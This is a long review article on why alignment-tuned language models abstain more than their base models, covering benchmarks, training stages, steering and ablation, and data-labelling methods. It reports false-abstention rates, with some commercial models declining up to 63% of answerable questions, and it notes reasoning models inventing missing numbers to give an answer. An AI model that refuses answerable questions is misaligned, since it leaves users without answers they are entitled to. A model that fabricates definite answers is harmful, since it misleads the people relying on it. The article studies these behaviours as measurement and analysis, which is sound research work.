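# Why alignment-tuned language models say "I don't know" more often: dedicated components or diffuse training effects

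## What counts as saying "I don't know", and what are the two explanations?

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Developers first train the network to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into an assistant that follows instructions and, if the developers succeed, behaves helpfully, honestly and safely. These tuned models often decline questions on which their base models would have guessed. Researchers have two kinds of explanation for this. The change may come from a small set of identifiable parts of the network, or it may be a diffuse effect of training on the whole network.

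*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) uses "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" as an example of a question about something fictional. A base model treats the question as the start of a document. In most documents, an author's name follows such a question, so the model produces a plausible name and may then add more questions and answers. The tuned version of the same model more often replies that it has no record of a novel with that title. If the question were about *Pride and Prejudice* instead, both versions should name Jane Austen.

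This difference is typical, but there are exceptions. Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, made an early comparison using 1,032 unanswerable and 2,337 answerable questions. The tuned InstructGPT models identified the unanswerable ones better than the GPT-3 models they came from, and a tuned model with 13 billion parameters (the weights set by training) beat an untuned relative with 65 billion. But Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues (2024), in *From Loops to Oops*, asked Pythia, a family of base models that share their training data and differ in size, to complete lists of facts about invented people, such as the manga drawn by an artist who does not exist. No model ever declined. The smallest invented about 15% of their entries and the larger ones over 30%. On list prompts of this kind, the instruction-tuned models in the study repeated themselves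 less than their base versions but invented more, so tuning a model to follow instructions does not by itself teach it to decline. A prompt that announces 25 items does push a model to produce 25, but the trends persisted when Ivgi and colleagues removed the number from lists about real subjects.

### Abstention and its neighbours

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer because the question, or the model's knowledge, does not support one. Saying "I don't know" is only one form of it. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner whose dog is prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram and who asks how much to give her. Nobody can answer without the dog's weight, so the model should ask for it. Pointing out that a question rests on a false premise also counts as abstention. False abstention is declining to answer a question that the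 model should have answered.

Hedging is close to abstention, but a hedged reply still gives an answer, as in "It was probably published in 1962, though I'm not certain." Papers differ on which of these replies count as abstention. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as any refusal to answer a query and treats it as a spectrum, with expressions of uncertainty and half-answers ("I can't answer, but I suppose...") as partial cases. Kirichenko and colleagues also count replies that express uncertainty or caveats instead of answering directly. Published abstention rates therefore include some replies that a stricter reader would call hedged answers.

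In a safety refusal, the model declines a request because answering would do harm. It may still be able to answer, for example when asked how to pick a lock. Wen and colleagues count such refusals as abstention, while Kirichenko and colleagues limit their benchmark to questions that nobody could answer definitively. Safety refusals and "I don't know" answers often use the same wording ("I'm sorry, but I can't..."), so they are easy to confuse in automatic counts.

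Numerical confidence is the probability a model assigns to its own output, and it can rise even as the model abstains more often. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) compares base and tuned models on 22,267 factual queries. The base models made between 38 and 104 high-confidence errors, at most half a percent of the queries. Tuning sharply increased these errors. In one model, Mistral-Nemo-12B, the calibration error (the average gap between the probabilities a model assigns to its answers and the share of them that are right) rose from 0.017 to 0.264. So a tuned model can say "I don't know" more often and still assign near-certain probability to a fabrication when it does answer.

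Agreement between repeated answers is another numerical sign of confidence. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) describes a test in which a base model and its tuned version each answered 200 questions ten times. The base model's ten answers to each question fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the tuned model's fell into 3.58. The grouping is based on overlap in wording, so some of that difference is in phrasing rather than belief. Consistent answers also don't necessarily mean that the tuned model knows the answer.

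Researchers also count abstentions differently. Yin and colleagues compared each reply with reference sentences that express uncertainty, and counted it as an abstention if the similarity exceeded 0.75. Kirichenko and colleagues had a second language model read the question and reply and judge, yes or no, whether the reply was an abstention. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 88% of a sample. The main figure usually reported is abstention recall, which has two definitions. Kirichenko and colleagues define it as the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. Wen and colleagues give a formula that adds to the denominator every answerable question the model got wrong, reasoning that the model should have abstained on those too. If a model abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions and gets 40 of 100 answerable ones wrong, its recall is 60% by the first definition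 and 60/140, or 43%, by the second.

### Three reasons to abstain

Wen and colleagues sort the causes of abstention into three categories: the query, the model's knowledge, and human values. The query can be the problem, as with "What causes the symptoms?", where the asker hasn't specified which symptoms. The model can also lack the knowledge to answer. "What is Christoph Schlingensief's occupation?" has an answer, but the name is rare enough that many models will not have learned it. The human values category covers harmful requests and questions that treat the model as a person, such as "Can you promise to keep my secrets?"

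They also express this as a formula. For a query *x* and a candidate answer *y*, *a(x)* measures how answerable the query is, *c(x,y)* measures the model's confidence in the answer, and *h(x,y)* measures how well the query and answer accord with human values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. The system should abstain fully if any of the three is 0 and answer fully if all are 1. In all other cases, the designer chooses a rule for combining them. The formula specifies an ideal system and does not imply that a trained network contains three separate quantities corresponding to *a*, *c* and *h*, or even one.

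The causes matter because most experiments cover only one of them. Yin and colleagues use five kinds of questions: matters without scientific consensus, speculation about the future, pure preference, arithmetic with too many unknowns, and philosophy. In all five, the problem is in the query, because more training text would not help the model answer. Ivgi and colleagues test knowledge instead, by asking about an invented manga artist. A model could get much better at handling questions about 2050 and still invent facts about obscure people, and a study that used only one kind of question would not detect the difference.

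Itai and colleagues made the three causes easier to compare by writing matched pairs of questions that differ only in the part that calls for abstention. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that name, and adding "2006" before "film" removes the ambiguity. For knowledge, they replace a real novel with an invented one, and for human values, they replace picking a lock with drafting a weekly meal plan.

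### From base model to assistant

Post-training usually runs through up to three stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts, using the same next-token objective as in pretraining. The second stage, preference training, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer people prefer, and the language model then learns to produce answers that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model and raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the model as it was before DPO began. The last and newest stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards answers that a program can check as correct, such as the final number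 in a mathematics problem.

Kirichenko and colleagues could compare these stages because the Tülu 3 models, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, come with a saved copy from each stage. They found that the effect on abstention differed by stage and by type of question. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) points out that most developers release no intermediate versions, and that many now interleave the stages instead of running them one after another. For most models, then, researchers can compare only the versions from before and after all the stages.

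Prompt format can distort even that comparison. Base models do not reliably follow an instruction alone, so researchers often show them a few worked examples first. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), for instance, the base model sees three question-and-answer pairs before the test question, while the tuned model gets only the question, in its chat format. This difference in format can account for a good part of a measured gap. When Yin and colleagues added instructions and examples to the prompt, the gap between a GPT-3 base model and its tuned successors narrowed considerably.

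The base model may also have been trained on chatbot output. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that for recent base models, including Llama and Mistral, training on the output of other language models cannot be ruled out. If a base model's training data included thousands of chatbot transcripts, it already contained examples of chatbots declining to answer, and a comparison before and after post-training will understate what post-training can do.

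### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. For each token of the input, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) called the residual stream. Its layers, in sequence, each read this vector and add something to it. A layer has two sublayers. The attention sublayer contains several attention heads, each of which copies information from earlier tokens to the current one. For example, a head at the question mark might copy information about the title *Starlight Reverie*. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer then works on the current token alone. It has thousands of neurons, each of which computes a single number, its activation, from the residual stream and adds its own fixed vector to the stream in proportion to that number.

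Leaving aside some rescaling steps, with *r* for the residual stream as it enters a layer, this comes to

*r′ = r + Σ W_h o_h*

*r_next = r′ + MLP(r′)*

where *o_h* is the output of head *h*, and *W_h* is the matrix that translates this output into the terms of the residual stream. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, write the attention step this way for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, 1,024 heads in all, and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers. The important thing is that everything is addition. Each head and each neuron makes a separate contribution to a shared total, so a researcher can remove one contribution and see what changes.

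After the last layer, the network converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability. Whether the model abstains often depends on the first word of its reply. If the "I" in "I don't have any record of..." has a higher logit than a surname, the model is more likely to decline.

The network's components are its attention heads, MLP sublayers and neurons. A property such as "this name is unfamiliar" doesn't need its own component. It may instead correspond to a direction, which is a vector in the space of activations. The residual stream would then lie further along that vector when the name is unfamiliar. Many neurons can contribute to one direction, and one neuron can contribute to many directions.

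### Steering and ablation

For each cause of abstention, Itai and colleagues ran 64 matched pairs of questions through the model and recorded the residual stream at the last token. They averaged the recordings for the questions that call for abstention and subtracted the average for the answerable ones. The direction *d* is this difference scaled to length one.

Steering then adds a multiple of this direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

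*x′ = x + m·d*

A positive *m* should make the model abstain more, and a negative *m* should make it abstain less. In Qwen3-4B, a small open model with 36 layers, an *m* of plus or minus 16 had these effects mainly in the middle layers, and random vectors had neither effect. Directions from unmatched sets of questions steered the model more weakly than directions from matched pairs. Subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, including length, topic and tone.

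Ablation instead removes something. Ablating a direction means subtracting from *x* the part that lies along *d*. Ablating a head or a neuron means replacing its output with zero or with its average over many prompts. If the model now guesses where it used to abstain, the removed part contributed to the abstention. If the model still abstains, the result is harder to interpret, because another part of the network may carry the same signal.

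A successful edit at one place in a model does not prove that the behaviour resides there. Wang and Veitch show this for truthfulness, which is not abstention, but the argument has the same form. Earlier work had picked out 16 of the 1,024 heads as important for truthfulness, because a simple classifier could use them to tell true from false answers. Steering at those 16 heads made the model more truthful, and steering at 16 random heads did much less (p ≈ 10⁻⁸). Wang and Veitch then replaced the standard steering vectors with edits optimised for the purpose. The 16 chosen heads now did about as well as retraining the attention output weights in every layer, but random heads often did just as well. They also tried 24 single heads at random, and 5 of these were as effective on their own. None of the 5 stood out on the classifier that had picked the original 16.

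*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) makes the related point that a successful edit shows that changing a component affects the rest of the network, but not that the component was necessary for the behaviour or was the best place to intervene. A random control helps, but Wang and Veitch's first comparison had one and was still misleading, so the control must get the same optimisation as the favoured site.

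### Two accounts and three questions

The component account attributes the rise in abstention to a small set of identifiable internal parts. In its strongest version, post-training builds a mechanism specifically for declining to answer. A weaker version is that post-training connects existing parts, such as a signal for unfamiliar names, to the words of a refusal. The evidence for the account is that single directions can raise or lower abstention, and some interpretability studies describe a compact circuit that determines whether a model answers or abstains. If the account is right, ablating those parts in a tuned model should restore the base model's guessing and leave most other abilities intact.

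On the distributed account, the rise is spread over many weights and many training examples, with no part dedicated to it. Post-training adjusts weights throughout the network, and the same training that teaches a model to decline also teaches it to be polite, to use lists and to stop when it has finished. Abstention may be part of this general shift in style. Kirichenko and colleagues found that abstention is uneven across types of question, which fits this account because a single dedicated component should work for all of them. This evidence is not decisive, though, since such a component could receive good inputs for some types of question and poor ones for others.

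Both accounts are compatible with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which *LLM Probability Concentration* takes as a starting point. This hypothesis holds that post-training adds little and mainly teaches a base model which of its existing ways of writing to use with users. A few attention heads could make that selection, or it could result from many small adjustments across the model.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three separate questions as one. One is where the network computes the behaviour when it answers a prompt. Steering and ablation can help answer this, subject to the cautions above.

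Another is where training changed the weights. The natural thing to examine is the difference between the tuned and base weights, *τ = θ_tuned − θ_base*. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* adds *τ* to the base model at scales from 0 to 1.25 and measures how random sampling changes. The same method would work for abstention. The size of the change in one part of *τ* proves little by itself, because *τ* also includes everything else the model learned during tuning.

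Another question is which training examples caused the change. The direct test is to retrain the model without some of them, but this takes a lot of computation. Influence functions instead estimate how the model's error on a test prompt would change if one training example counted for slightly more. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) applies them to individual units inside the network to estimate which training data shaped each unit.

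The answers can differ widely, as they do for that study's main example, the induction head. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "A B" occurred earlier in the text and "A" comes up again, the head raises the probability of "B". Only a few heads carry out this computation, but the model need not have learned it from any one kind of document, because repeated patterns occur in news stories, computer code, legal contracts and song lyrics.

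The same can hold for abstention, as a toy model with invented numbers shows. Suppose one neuron has an activation of 4 when a name is unfamiliar and 0 when it is familiar. The base model multiplies this activation by a weight of 0.1 and adds the result to the logit of "I don't know", which is otherwise −1. The most likely surname has a logit of 5. An unfamiliar name raises the logit of "I don't know" to only −0.6, so the model guesses. Post-training then raises the weight to 2. The logit for an unfamiliar name becomes −1 + 8 = 7, so the model abstains, while on familiar names the neuron's activation is 0 and the model answers as before. The computation runs through one neuron, and training changed only one weight. But suppose 10,000 dialogues about medicine, sport, law and cookery produced this change, each adding 0.00019 to the weight. Removing any one of them would lower the logit by less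 than a thousandth, so no single example or small group of examples is responsible.

Training could also have produced a similar result by leaving that weight at 0.1 and making tiny changes to thousands of weights in earlier layers, which together raise the neuron's activation on unfamiliar names from 4 to 70. The logit is then −1 + 7 = 6, and the model again abstains. Ablating the neuron restores the guess in either case, so a researcher cannot tell from the ablation alone whether training changed one weight or thousands.

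## Does post-training make models abstain more, and at which stage?

Post-training usually makes models abstain more on questions they should decline. Kirichenko and colleagues followed one family of models through its training stages and found the largest gain after preference training. Other models abstained much less after developers trained them to reason. The overall size of the gain is harder to determine because it depends on how researchers score abstention and whether they test the base model fairly.

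### Scoring abstention

Suppose a test contains 100 unanswerable questions and 100 answerable ones. The base model abstains on 20 of the unanswerable questions and 2 of the answerable ones. The tuned model abstains on 60 and 25, respectively.

Abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains, rises from 20% to 60%. The false-abstention rate, the share of answerable questions on which it abstains, rises from 2% to 25%. Precision, the share of abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, falls from 91% (20 out of 22) for the base model to 71% (60 out of 85) for the tuned model. Some papers combine recall and precision into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here rises from 0.33 to 0.65.

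The tuned model has much better recall and F1, but it declines to answer one in four answerable questions. Precision depends on the mix of questions. If the test had 1,000 answerable questions instead of 100, the same tuned model would wrongly abstain on 250 of them, and its precision would drop to 19% without any change in its behaviour. Most questions people ask a chatbot probably have answers, so precision is likely to be lower in everyday use than on a test where half the questions are unanswerable.

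Higher recall alone doesn't show that a model has become better at telling the two kinds of question apart, because recall also rises when the model lowers its threshold for abstaining. Suppose a model abstains when its doubt about a question exceeds a threshold, and doubt is normally distributed with the same spread for both kinds of question. The base model's abstention rates of 20% and 2% then put the two averages 1.2 standard deviations apart, while the tuned model's rates of 60% and 25% put them only 0.9 apart. On these assumptions, the tuned model separates the questions slightly worse and abstains more only because its threshold is lower.

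### What AbstentionBench measures

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets and about 35,000 questions, most of them from earlier research. Kirichenko and colleagues sort the unanswerable ones into six scenarios. Some questions have no known answer, such as unsolved scientific problems. Others rest on a false premise ("Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?"), ask for a personal opinion, or concern facts that have changed since the model's training data ended. A question may also leave the user's intent unclear, for instance by not saying which country it is about. In the last scenario, the problem lacks a fact needed to answer it, like the dog's weight in the prednisone question. To get more of these, the researchers took ordinary maths and science problems and deleted everything before the final question, leaving only, for example, "How many apples does she have left?"

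A small tuned model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judges whether each reply is an abstention. Kirichenko's team labelled 300 replies by hand, used half to refine the judge, and measured its 88% accuracy on the other half. The judge missed 17% of the abstentions that the human annotators had found, and 14% of the replies it counted as abstentions were not. All 300 replies came from tuned models. The judge's prompt also includes the benchmark's own label for the question, with a warning that the label may be wrong. The label could make the judge more likely to count doubtful replies to unanswerable questions as abstentions, which would inflate recall.

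### From the base model to RLVR

Kirichenko's team ran the Tülu 3 comparison at two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The table gives average abstention recall and the average accuracy of answers to answerable questions.

| Stage | Recall, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Recall, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| After SFT | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
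| After DPO | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| After RLVR | 0.51 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.79 |

Over the course of post-training, recall rose by 7 points in the 8B model and 17 points in the 70B model. DPO added 10 points at both sizes, while SFT added 8 points at 70B and none at 8B.

The average at 8B is flat because recall rose in some scenarios and fell in others. Through SFT and DPO, it improved in most scenarios, but on questions with missing context it fell sharply during SFT and stayed below the base model's level. This scenario counts heavily in the average because it covers 12 of the benchmark's 30 question sets (some datasets supply several). Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the Tülu training data contained few prompts of this kind. They found the same pattern at 70B.

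Over-abstention was rarely a problem, as precision was close to 1 for most models on most datasets. The exception in the Tülu models was questions about recent events, where post-training lowered precision by making the models more likely to decline even when the answer they had learned was still correct.

Abstention falls by only 2 points after RLVR at 8B and 1 point at 70B, while the gain from DPO is at least five times as large. Kirichenko and colleagues call the fall surprising and propose that rewarding clearly correct answers unduly influences how the model handles questions without a clear correct answer. But they sampled replies with a single fixed random seed, so a difference this small is weak evidence by itself.

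Part of the Tülu gain may come from practice on similar questions. Tülu's training data included the training portion of CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should not simply comply with, and seven of AbstentionBench's 30 question sets come from the same collection. Kirichenko and colleagues raise this concern only for Tülu and a related family, OLMo. The overlap probably does not explain the whole rise, because Meta's own tuned versions of Llama 3.1 also improved. Their recall rose from 0.44 to 0.66 at 8B and from 0.49 to 0.64 at 70B. Meta trained these versions with several rounds of SFT and DPO. At 70B, questions with missing context were again difficult, as were subjective ones.

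### How much of the rise is phrasing?

The gains over the base model may partly reflect prompt format. Kirichenko's team gave the tuned models each question in their chat format, which the base models lack. A base model might continue a bare question with a forum thread in which one person guesses and another says that it depends. The judge gave each continuation a single label, and the human check included no base-model replies.

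This could distort the result in either direction. A base model might guess simply because "I don't know" rarely follows a lone question in a document, and it might decline if it saw a few worked examples first. In that case the comparison overstates the rise. But if a base model continues the text without answering and the judge counts this as abstention, the comparison understates the rise. The base model's recall of 0.44 gives some reason to suspect an understatement, because that is a lot of abstention for a model that nobody has trained to abstain. The Pythia base models that Ivgi and colleagues tested never declined at all. That contrast does not settle the matter, because the questions were very different and a document can easily say that nobody knows whether some conjecture is true.

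SFT raised the 8B model's accuracy from 0.42 to 0.65. Training on example answers is unlikely to teach a model that many new facts, so much of the jump presumably comes from giving answers in a form the correctness judge can recognise. If format can shift accuracy by as much as 20 points, it could also account for a 7-point shift in recall.

Comparisons between the tuned checkpoints avoid this problem because all of them use the chat format, so the 10-point gain from DPO is better evidence than any figure that involves the base model. However, the judge counts many caveats as abstention. For questions about changing facts, its instructions explicitly count an approximate answer as abstention if a disclaimer about the model's training cutoff follows it. A model that learned during DPO to add such disclaimers to the same guesses would score higher on recall even though it still gave every guess.

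A fairer test would give base and tuned models the same worked examples, including some that end in "I don't know". Another option is to fix the wording in advance. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model that learns to write exactly "I don't know" inside a box, so a program can count abstentions without a judge. This makes abstentions unambiguous, but only for models that have learned the convention.

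### Training for reasoning

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, with the tuned models they were built from. Recall fell from 0.66 in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct to 0.46 in DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B, and from 0.71 in Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct to 0.43 in s1.1. The 24% average drop they report is therefore 24 percentage points, which is more than a third of the original recall. DeepSeek's model scored slightly below the untuned Llama 3.1 70B, which had a recall of 0.49.

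Both models answered more questions correctly than their predecessors, but recall fell even in maths and science, the fields that reasoning training emphasises. When a problem lacked a number, the models often made one up and used it to solve the problem. When the researchers capped s1.1's reasoning at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens, higher caps improved accuracy but left recall flat on one set of truncated maths problems and lowered it on another set of unanswerable ones.

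The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also finds that reasoning models recognize that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain in their answers. Kirichenko's team may have made this mismatch worse by inserting the words "Final Answer" after the reasoning to make the models stop and respond. After that heading, a model is probably more likely to write a number than to ask for missing information, and the ordinary tuned models did not get the heading.

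The 24 points can't be attributed to RLVR either, because DeepSeek's distilled model and s1.1 both learned to reason through supervised fine-tuning on chains that a stronger model had written. Only the Tülu comparison shows RLVR's own effect on abstention, which is a point or two. OpenAI's o1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, had a recall of 0.66, about the same as the ordinary tuned models. OpenAI has not released the version of o1 from before that training, so outsiders can't tell whether its recall fell. In principle, rewarding correct answers favours guessing because declining earns nothing, but AbstentionBench gives little direct evidence of how strong this effect is.

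### Newer models

The newest models in AbstentionBench date from early 2025, and the Llama 3.1 family dates from 2024. Later research supports the view that ordinary post-training does not reliably teach abstention. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a 3-billion-parameter model specifically to decline unanswerable questions and explain what was missing. On such questions, the model matched or beat much larger models without that training. Among those larger models, neither size nor stronger general reasoning consistently improved abstention. Size also made little difference in AbstentionBench, where Meta's tuned Llama 3.1 models scored 0.66, 0.64 and 0.68 at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

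Recent commercial models differ widely in how often they abstain. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, tested eight of them on 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from research papers about the Arctic. Each question had four answers, one of them correct, and a fifth option, "I abstain from answering". A second version of each question replaced the correct answer with a wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. Each model answered both versions three times.

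| Model | Abstention, correct answer present | Abstention, correct answer removed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4% | 10.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% |

The first column shows the false-abstention rate, which ranges from 0% to 63%. Removing the correct answer increased abstention by only 5 points on average. After correction for testing eight models, the increase was statistically significant for just two, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra. The models therefore differ mostly in how readily they abstain in general, not in how they respond to the missing answer.

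A false abstention in this test can be a reasonable decision. The rates that Wilcox and colleagues publish imply roughly the following results for every 100 questions whose correct answer was available. ChatGPT 5.6 Terra answered all of them and got about 52 right and 48 wrong, while ChatGPT Astra answered 37 and got about 34 right and 3 wrong. A researcher checking facts for a paper might well prefer Astra, which made far fewer errors even though it gave fewer correct answers. The scoring counts all 63 of Astra's abstentions as mistakes because a correct option existed, whether or not the model could have identified it. AbstentionBench has a similar limitation. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* points out that the benchmark divides questions only into answerable and unanswerable, with no category for answerable questions that are too hard for the model.

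Language models wrote and checked the Arctic questions, and no expert reviewed them, so some abstentions may be reasonable responses to faulty questions. The explicit option to abstain may also raise the abstention rate. The recall figures are not comparable with those of AbstentionBench because Wilcox and colleagues use Wen and colleagues' definition.

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, tests factual knowledge without multiple-choice options. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience* with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000 private questions, which models must answer without tools, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of replies that are not correct, including partial answers and abstentions.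 If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%. The benchmark also has a net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which is 50 in this example.

Gemini 4 Argon (4%), Gemini 4 Carbon (11%) and Command A+ (14%) have the lowest hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page. Newer models are not necessarily more cautious. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, had rates of 59% and 55% at their highest effort setting (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026), which means they guessed more often than not when they did not know an answer.

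A good net score is possible with or without much abstention. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' page, 54. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 46 and had the highest accuracy, 68%, so it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and guessed on roughly two thirds of those it could not answer correctly. Net scores have risen steeply since the benchmark's launch in 2025, when Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. A low hallucination rate does not prove good judgment, because a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. The lowest rate on the older results page, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, is 1% and belongs to MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model.

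### Why comparing companies does not isolate tuning

These tables do not reliably rank companies by how much their post-training encourages abstention, because the models differ in too many other ways. Their base models learned from different text and know different things, and the companies do not publish those base models for comparison. Knowledge also affects the hallucination rate directly, because the rate covers only the questions a model failed to answer correctly. A model that knows more fails on fewer and probably harder questions, and it may behave differently on those.

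Products also differ in their default instructions and effort levels, which companies set themselves. In AbstentionBench, a system prompt that described when to abstain raised recall with no change to the weights. Artificial Analysis lists some Claude entries with a named fallback model, so a single score may not come from a single network. Results also vary among one company's models. ChatGPT Astra abstained most in the Arctic test and two other ChatGPT models abstained least, while the later GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on most of the AA-Omniscience questions it could not answer.

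A cleaner comparison keeps the base model fixed and varies only the post-training. AbstentionBench allows this because Kirichenko and colleagues tested two post-trained versions of the Llama 3.1 base models, Meta's own and the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3, each in its chat format. At 70B, the final models had almost equal recall, 0.64 for Meta's and 0.66 for Tülu. At 8B, Meta's model reached 0.66 and Tülu only 0.51. This 15-point difference, due to the choice of training data and methods, is about twice the gap between the final Tülu model and its base.

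## What in the training data and the reward teaches a model to abstain?

Developers can teach a model to abstain with example answers, with comparisons between answers, or with a reward that makes wrong guesses costly.

Each method has to overcome a tendency to produce falsehoods that comes from pretraining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that a base model will produce falsehoods even if its training text contains none. The argument applies to facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Adding abstentions to the text does not solve the problem. The proof assumes a well-calibrated model, which next-token training tends to produce. Post-training can make the model less well calibrated,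 in which case the result no longer applies.

### Example answers that say "I don't know"

The simplest method is to include "I don't know" among the example answers for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), but it is hard to choose which questions should get that answer. If annotators write the correct answer to every question, some of those answers will be new to the model, and it learns to give a specific answer whether or not it knows. If they write "I don't know" whenever they don't know the answer themselves, the model learns to decline some questions it could have answered.

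*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) first asks the model every question in the training set once. Questions it answers correctly go into a "certain" set, and the rest go into an "uncertain" set. In the main version of the method, each question keeps its correct answer, followed by "I am sure" in the certain set or "I am unsure" in the uncertain set. A variant replaces the answers in the uncertain set with phrases such as "It is impossible to know", taken from Yin and colleagues' list. The model is then trained on this data with ordinary SFT.

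One test question was where Blaine Willenborg was born, and the correct answer is Miami. A model fine-tuned only on correct answers replied New York, while the model trained on the replacement phrases replied that it is not known. The second reply is also false, since the birthplace is known, but it is a better reply from a model that lacks the information.

The replacement variant shows most clearly whether abstention follows the model's knowledge. The table covers ParaRel, which asks for short facts, and MMLU, whose exam questions have four options, so random guessing gets 25% of them right.

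| Questions and model | Base model's accuracy, all questions | Share answered after tuning | Base model's accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, LLaMA-13B | 41.5% | 44.0% | 78.5% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-13B | 41.4% | 42.5% | 55.5% |
| MMLU, LLaMA-7B | 26.8% | 9.6% | 41.2% |
| MMLU, OpenLLaMA-3B | 21.2% | 5.8% | 18.4% |

On ParaRel, the tuned model mostly kept answering the questions that its base model could answer. The figures imply that the base model would have got only about 12% of the declined questions right. The 7B model lost very little by declining 90% of the MMLU questions, because its base model would have scored about 25% on them, no better than chance. Lucky guesses put about a quarter of the questions in the "certain" set, which makes the sorting method unreliable on MMLU.

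However, the variant also loses correct answers. On 100 ParaRel questions, the 13B model with ordinary fine-tuning got about 67 right and 33 wrong. With the replacement phrases, it got 38 right and 6 wrong and declined 56, so it avoided about 27 errors but lost about 28 correct answers. This is partly because the questions were sorted before fine-tuning, when the model answered only 42% of them correctly. Many questions that it could have answered after some practice with the format went into the uncertain set. The main version avoids some of this loss by keeping the correct answers in the training data.

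Zhang and colleagues also tested their models on Yin and colleagues' unanswerable questions. The 13B base model declined to answer 28% of them when the prompt allowed it to. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered this rate to 12%, while the main version of R-Tuning raised it to 97%. The 3B model followed the same pattern, but ordinary fine-tuning raised the 7B model's rate from 17% to 35%, so training on answers alone does not always suppress abstention. The test had no answerable questions, so a model that declined everything would have scored 100%.

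### Copying the answers to unfamiliar questions

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, explain how such labels carry over to new questions. Some questions in any fine-tuning set concern things the base model never learned. The model has no good way to predict the answer to each one, but it can still reduce its training error by learning what answers to such questions look like in general. Their hypothesis is that the model learns the best single guess for all unfamiliar questions,

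*P_unf = argmin_P Σ L(P, s_i)*

where the sum runs over the unfamiliar training examples, *s_i* is the target for example *i*, and *L* is the training loss. The distribution *P* cannot depend on the question. For SFT, the best choice is to match the frequencies of the target answers.

Suppose 100 unfamiliar training questions ask where someone was born, and 20 of the answers are London. The best fixed guess gives each city a probability equal to its share of the answers, so London gets 20%. A model that has learned this will answer a new question about an obscure person with a plausible city. If all 100 answers are instead "I don't know", the best fixed guess gives "I don't know" a probability of 100%.

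To test this, Kang's team fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on several versions of the same data that differed only in their labels. In one MMLU experiment, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, but the labels for unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. As test questions became less familiar, the model's predictions moved closer to half B and half C. A second model, trained on evenly spread labels for all questions, moved towards 25% for each letter.

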